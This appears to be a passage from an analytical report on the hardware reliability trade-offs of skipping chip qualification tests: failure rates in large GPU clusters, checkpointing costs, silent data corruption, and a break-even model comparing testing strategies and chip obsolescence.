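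These tests would have had a good chance of finding all three historical flaws, but only if the engineers tested the right version, in the right system, at the voltage it would receive in use. They could still miss a weakness in a new material if none of the stresses accelerates that weakness.

### Partial protections

Using more than one supplier limits how much of the fleet a flaw can reach. If each manufacturing process has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, an actor that relies on one process has a 10% chance of losing its whole fleet. Splitting the fleet evenly between two unrelated processes cuts that chance to 1% but raises the chance of losing half from zero to 18%. The average loss is still 10%, so the split makes sense only if the actor can manage on half its chips.

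Tesla is taking this approach with its AI5 chip. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the design taped out at Samsung several months after it did at TSMC. Using two foundries protects Tesla if one foundry's process has a flaw, but a mistake in the circuit itself, like Cougar Point's, could be in both versions. A second process also needs its own layout and process tests.

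An actor with only one factory could keep some wafers on the previous recipe for a few months after each change. It could also keep the chips from each production lot together in one part of the data centre. If it spread them around, a bad lot could interrupt every large job instead of one. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* similarly recommends keeping copies of data independent as the best way to avoid correlated faults.

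Firmware updates can go out in stages too. Vashishtha describes one that moved through a cluster zone by zone and stopped automatically after six days because too many machines in one zone had rebooted badly. Those machines had hung before the update reached them, so Vashishtha corrected the check to exclude them and finished the rollout nine days later. Such a rollout can catch crashes, but damage from excess voltage may take months to appear, and by then the update could have reached the whole fleet. An actor that wanted to raise its chips' voltage should first try the new setting on the modules it ages ahead of the rest, and compare each one with its own earlier readings.

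A lower voltage would have helped in all three cases. It slows wear in the insulators and transistors, and it also protects the package. A 10% voltage cut reduces power by about 29%, and if the temperature swings shrink in proportion, solder joints last about twice as long. The cut has to come before the damage occurs, which is another reason to start the chips at a low voltage while the tests are still running.

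An AI system that runs on its own chips has another reason to diversify, because it needs working computers to find a flaw and design the repair. Running even a few per cent of its capacity on purchased chips made with a different process could keep that work going while the factory made replacements.

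## What more frequent failures cost, and when an earlier start pays

The most dangerous result of skipping tests is a flaw shared by the whole fleet. A more ordinary result is that chips fail one at a time, but more often. AI data centres already cope with frequent failures in hardware that passed its tests, and these failures disrupt a service that answers separate requests much less than one large training job. Skipping the tests lets a self-supplying actor start up to three months earlier if it would otherwise have waited for them, but it gains very little if it would have made chips during the tests anyway.

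### How often qualified hardware fails

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. The most common cause was the high-bandwidth memory (23%), followed by the devices on a server's internal PCIe links (18%). Computing errors in the GPU itself used to be the top cause but had fallen to 7%, partly because Meta had begun removing faulty GPUs quickly. The job still spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

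Most interruptions don't mean a chip has died. In an earlier Meta run on 16,384 GPUs, faulty GPUs and memory caused 220 stoppages in 54 days, which people often quote as a 9% yearly failure rate. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that a restart clears most memory errors, because the chip swaps in a spare row of memory, and prefers to count replacements. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, operators physically replaced only six cards, which works out to 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% a year for the newer H100. Six replacements are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest fewer than 1% of chips die each year.

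Whole servers fail more often than single chips. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that an average of about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month over two years, and 5% crashed in the worst month. The main cause was the board that holds the GPUs, which the vendor usually had to repair or replace. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve so that it could always restart a job at full size.

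*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, or about seven minutes of downtime a day for each server. From simulations, the team estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity, or about a quarter of that if availability rose to 99.9%. Memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware on Delta, but it was the top cause of interruptions at Meta. So a self-supplying actor could not tell from other operators' data which part of its own system would cause the most trouble.

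New hardware can fail much more often at first. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI accelerators of a new type. At first, jobs on more than 1,440 of them ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing. Many failed in the first 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data, so the engineers began testing each server before giving it work. They also automated the search for faults. Between March and July 2025, the average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes, and effective utilisation rose from 12% to 94%. These were new platforms, not unqualified chips, and some of the trouble came from immature software. But the results show that better operations can make up for much of the loss from frequent failures.

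Failures also tend to concentrate in a few machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that in a cluster of 504 GPUs, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) explains that owners can't identify such servers in advance, so they count each server's failures and retire the worst. The same policy would help an actor with less-tested chips if the extra failures came from a weak minority, but it would not help with wear-out.

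### What a failure costs a training job

Because one failure normally stops a whole training job, the job regularly saves its state in a checkpoint. If saving takes a time δ, the job saves once every *T*, failures come a time *M* apart on average, and each restart takes *R*, the share of time lost is

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the job has to repeat, because a failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The third is the time spent restarting. Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when

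*T* = √(2δ*M*)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula. Lablup measured the inputs on its cluster. A save took 18 seconds in the main phase of training, failures came 56.2 hours apart, and loading after a restart took 33 minutes. The table shows what would happen if the job failed ten times as often.

| | As measured | Ten times as many failures |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 56.2 hours | 5.6 hours |
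| Best time between checkpoints | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Lost to saving and repeated work | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Lost to restarts | 1.0% | 9.8% |
| Total lost | 2.3% | 14% |

With more frequent saves, the loss from repeated work grows only with the square root of the failure rate, while the restart loss grows in direct proportion to it. *SPARe* (2026) gives a different formula for jobs in which restarts dominate, but with these inputs it lengthens the best interval between saves only from 14 minutes to 15. Faster restarts help much more. Microsoft's recovery time of about 10 minutes would cut the total loss from 14% to about 7%.

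Most interruptions have causes other than dead chips, so ten times as many dead chips would increase interruptions by much less than tenfold. If the share of chips that die each year rose from 1% to 10%, the 480 GPUs that Lablup's cluster used for training would have about 43 more failures a year. The time between interruptions would fall from 56 hours to 44, and the total loss would rise from 2.3% to 2.8%.

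A job on 100,000 GPUs is much more vulnerable to failures. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes at that size, which works out to nearly three times as many per server as in Meta's smaller job. Restarting takes 10 minutes even after a lot of work to speed it up, partly because connecting the GPUs to each other takes about 200 seconds for 98,000 of them, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. That leaves 8 useful minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

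Their solution is to divide the GPUs into groups, each of which trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. The groups combine their results after every step. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and it copies the latest state from the others, which keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which raises useful time to 80%. The team checked the effect on model quality only with 256 GPUs and found no significant loss.

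Even this method would not work if interruptions became ten times as frequent. A three-minute stall every 1.8 minutes would leave no time for training. An actor whose chips failed that often would have to divide its fleet among smaller jobs or find a way to shorten the stall further.

### Answering requests

Failures matter much less during inference, when chips run a finished model. The model's weights don't change, so there are no checkpoints to save or training steps to repeat. A failure also stops only the group of chips that shares one copy of the model.

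Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, tested recovery from chip failures in Huawei's inference system, using a copy of DeepSeek V3 spread over 80 chips. A full restart took 83.1 seconds. Their method kept the surviving chips running, moved the unfinished requests to them and recovered in 10.2 seconds. If the dead chip held the only copy of some weights, the system could often do without them, because DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised parts. Losing one in 32 of these parts barely reduced its accuracy.

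If 100,000 chips worked in groups of 80, 1,000 chips failed every day, and each failure stopped its group for the full 83 seconds, the fleet would lose less than 0.1% of its time to the stalls. Losing 1% of the chips each day would be a much bigger problem than the interruptions. An actor could therefore use less-tested chips for inference first and keep its proven chips for the largest training jobs.

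### Chips that return wrong answers

A chip that stops is easier to deal with than one that keeps running but sometimes computes wrong results without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about, and says the cause is often a defect in the silicon.

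*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports how often such chips produce wrong outputs, based on checks added to thousands of training jobs on AI accelerators already known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days per chip. If one chip in a thousand were this bad, a fleet of 100,000 would produce about two wrong outputs a day.

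Most of these would do little harm in inference, where each affects one reply or a few. In training, an error can spread into the whole model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately flipped bits while training small language models. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss, the measure of how badly the model predicts text, but later training steps repaired most of the damage. Errors in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to barely changed the loss at the time, but left the largest difference at the end of training. Operators who watch only the loss could therefore miss the most harmful errors.

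Finding the faulty machine is slow too. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors or silent corruption, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

The standard reliability tests would not have caught many of these chips. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a sample of 231 has a 21% chance of containing any. A defective chip that averages one error every 45 days has about a 60% chance of making one during a 1,000-hour test, and the engineers would have to check every result to see it. Testing every chip would probably not find them all either. Pattabiraman and colleagues say that new hardware is becoming harder to test thoroughly because it is more complex and varies more. Ageing can also cause such faults later, and no test before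 installation would find those.

Skipping qualification could still make the problem worse. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists hidden silicon defects, ageing, and aggressive voltage and clock settings among the causes of lasting faults. An actor that skipped burn-in would install more chips with hidden defects, and one that raised the voltage to gain speed would age its chips faster. Lowering the voltage without slowing the clock enough could also cause errors, because signals may arrive too late.

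The best protection is to check the results continuously. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of two language models, reports that hash checks caught defective GPUs. A hash is a short code calculated from a block of data, so two machines can compare hashes to see whether they hold the same values. The checks caught errors in the arithmetic circuits, which ordinary memory error correction doesn't cover. One faulty machine had taken part in earlier runs and caused only subtle symptoms.

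Xia and colleagues' own protection added 1.65 to 6.76% to the running time. It repeats the most sensitive calculations to see whether the results match, and checks the others for unusual values. They designed it for errors that occur once and disappear. A chip with a permanent defect may make the same mistake both times, so the two results would match. An actor worried about worn or defective chips should compare results between machines, as Meta does when it runs identical training on single servers and looks for the one with a different result. An owner of fully qualified chips would need much the same checks, so the extra computing doesn't count heavily against skipping the tests.

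### A break-even model

This break-even model is an original calculation, and all its inputs are assumptions. A factory makes chips at a constant rate for 24 months. The tests take three months, and the results let the owner prevent some failures, for example by showing which voltage is safe. Without the results, an extra fraction *f* of the working chips fails every month. The owner doesn't repair or replace failed chips.

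If the owner skips the tests and installs every chip at once, the fleet's total output by month *H*, measured in months of production multiplied by months of use, is

[*H* − (1 − *e*^(−*fH*)) / *f*] / *f*

With no extra failures, this becomes *H*²/2, or 288 over 24 months. An owner that waits for the test results before starting production has only 21 months left, so its output is 21²/2, or 220.5. An owner that makes chips during the tests and stores them until the results arrive loses only the output those chips would have produced in the first three months, which leaves 283.5. The table gives each plan's output as a share of 288.

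| Plan | 0.2% extra failures a month | 1% | 3.6% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the results, then start production | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Make chips during the tests, install them afterwards | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Skip the tests | 98.4% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| Install chips at once and test alongside | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Skipping the tests is better than waiting for them if extra failures stay below about 3.6% a month. At that rate, about 35% of chips would fail within a year, which is a lot to accept for a three-month head start. Skipping is better than making chips at risk and storing them only if extra failures stay below 0.2% a month, or about 2.4% a year, because the stored chips lose so little time that even a small rise in failures cancels the gain.

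In every column, installing chips immediately and running the tests at the same time is better than skipping the tests, because the owner gets the same early start and can stop the extra failures after three months. It is also better than storing the chips, unless extra failures exceed about 4.8% a month. An owner losing chips that fast would notice within weeks and could stop installing them.

The last row assumes that the owner can fix chips already in use by changing their settings. That may not fix a flaw in the metal or solder, in which case the factory would have to make corrected chips. If these arrived five months after the test results, testing alongside would still give 84% of the ideal output at 3.6% extra failures a month, compared with 76.5% for skipping. Storing the first three months' chips would not help here, because they would have the same flaw.

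The standard tests use up 231 chips, about 0.2% of a year's output for a factory making 10,000 chips a month. Testing in parallel is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than about 0.3% of chips from failing each year. For a factory making 1,000 chips a month, the threshold is about 3% a year, so a small producer has more reason to test fewer samples.

The planned period of use matters even more. If the owner cares only about the first 12 months, skipping the tests is better than waiting for them as long as it causes less than about 17% extra failures a month. Over five years, skipping is better only below about 0.5%. A longer period makes a three-month delay less important and gives the extra failures more time to add up.

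### Training jobs and shared flaws

The model counts only chips that die, so it suits inference best. In training, a dead chip also interrupts the other chips in its job. If the fleet runs jobs of 100,000 chips and every dead chip causes one more stall, then on Salpekar and colleagues' figures, the failure rates at which starting early breaks even with waiting fall sharply.

| Use of the chips | Highest extra failure rate at which skipping beats waiting |
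|---|---|
| Inference | 3.6% a month |
| Training, with 3-minute stalls | 1.6% a month |
| Training, with 10-minute restarts | 0.4% a month |

An actor could avoid part of this loss by running smaller jobs. But if each restart takes 10 minutes, skipping the tests would lose more than waiting would, even at 5% extra failures a year, a rate that looks quite acceptable for inference.

A shared flaw adds a different risk. Suppose every chip dies after exactly 12 months of use, the owner notices when the first ones die, and corrected chips arrive six months later. The fleet would stop growing in month 12 and would be half its planned size in month 24. Over those 24 months, it would produce 25% less than planned, about the same loss as waiting three months for the tests. If the chips died after six months, the loss would be 50%.

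So compared with an owner that waits for the tests, an owner that skips them could still get more output on average, even with a substantial chance of such a flaw. Compared with an owner that makes chips at risk and stores them, the gain from skipping is only 1.6% of total output. A 6% chance of the 12-month flaw cancels that gain, as does a 3% chance of the six-month flaw, if the tests would have revealed the flaw and let the owner prevent it. These are averages, and an actor that depends on its own chips might not want to risk half its fleet even at those odds.

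Testing while the fleet runs would greatly reduce the loss from some flaws. If the 12-month flaw were a weak insulator, the owner would see it in a test result in month 3 and lower the voltage by 5%. By the earlier estimates, that would make the insulator last at least five times as long and reduce speed by 6%. The fleet would lose about 6% of its output over 24 months instead of 25%.

### How fast AI chips become obsolete

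People publicly disagree about how long an AI chip stays useful. The investor Michael Burry argues that the large technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years and will understate that cost by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that both could be partly right, because a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs.

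The chips last well physically. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. 박 (2026) reports in *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* that the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract running until 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020. Owners can train on the newest chips and move older ones to inference.

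The price of computing falls over time. According to Zeoli, the rent for an A100 fell by about 18% a year, from $4.10 an hour in 2020 to between $1.02 and $1.58 in 2026. The H100's rent was more volatile. It was above $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025 but recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity sold out.

If computing loses value over time, early computing is worth relatively more, which favours skipping the tests, but the effect is small. If the value falls by 18% a year, the break-even rate compared with waiting rises from 3.6% extra failures a month to 4.0%. If it falls by 45% a year, which is Zeoli's estimate of the drop in an H100's income between its first and second years, the rate rises to 5.1%. Compared with making chips at risk and storing them, an 18% yearly fall raises the break-even rate from 0.2% to about 0.25%.

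How long the owner keeps its chips has a larger effect. If it keeps them for five years and their value falls by 18% a year, skipping beats waiting only below about 0.7% a month. Scarce electricity could shorten that time, because newer chips usually do more work per watt. But Rajgopal notes that new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling, so an owner may have no better use for an old hall than running its old chips.

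Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, with about $50,000 of that in the first two. An actor that accepted a two-year life to shorten its tests would therefore recover the chip's price but give up about half of its potential earnings. If the actor expected to be short of computing for more than two years, it would do better to start using the chips after the short tests and keep them running for as long as they last.
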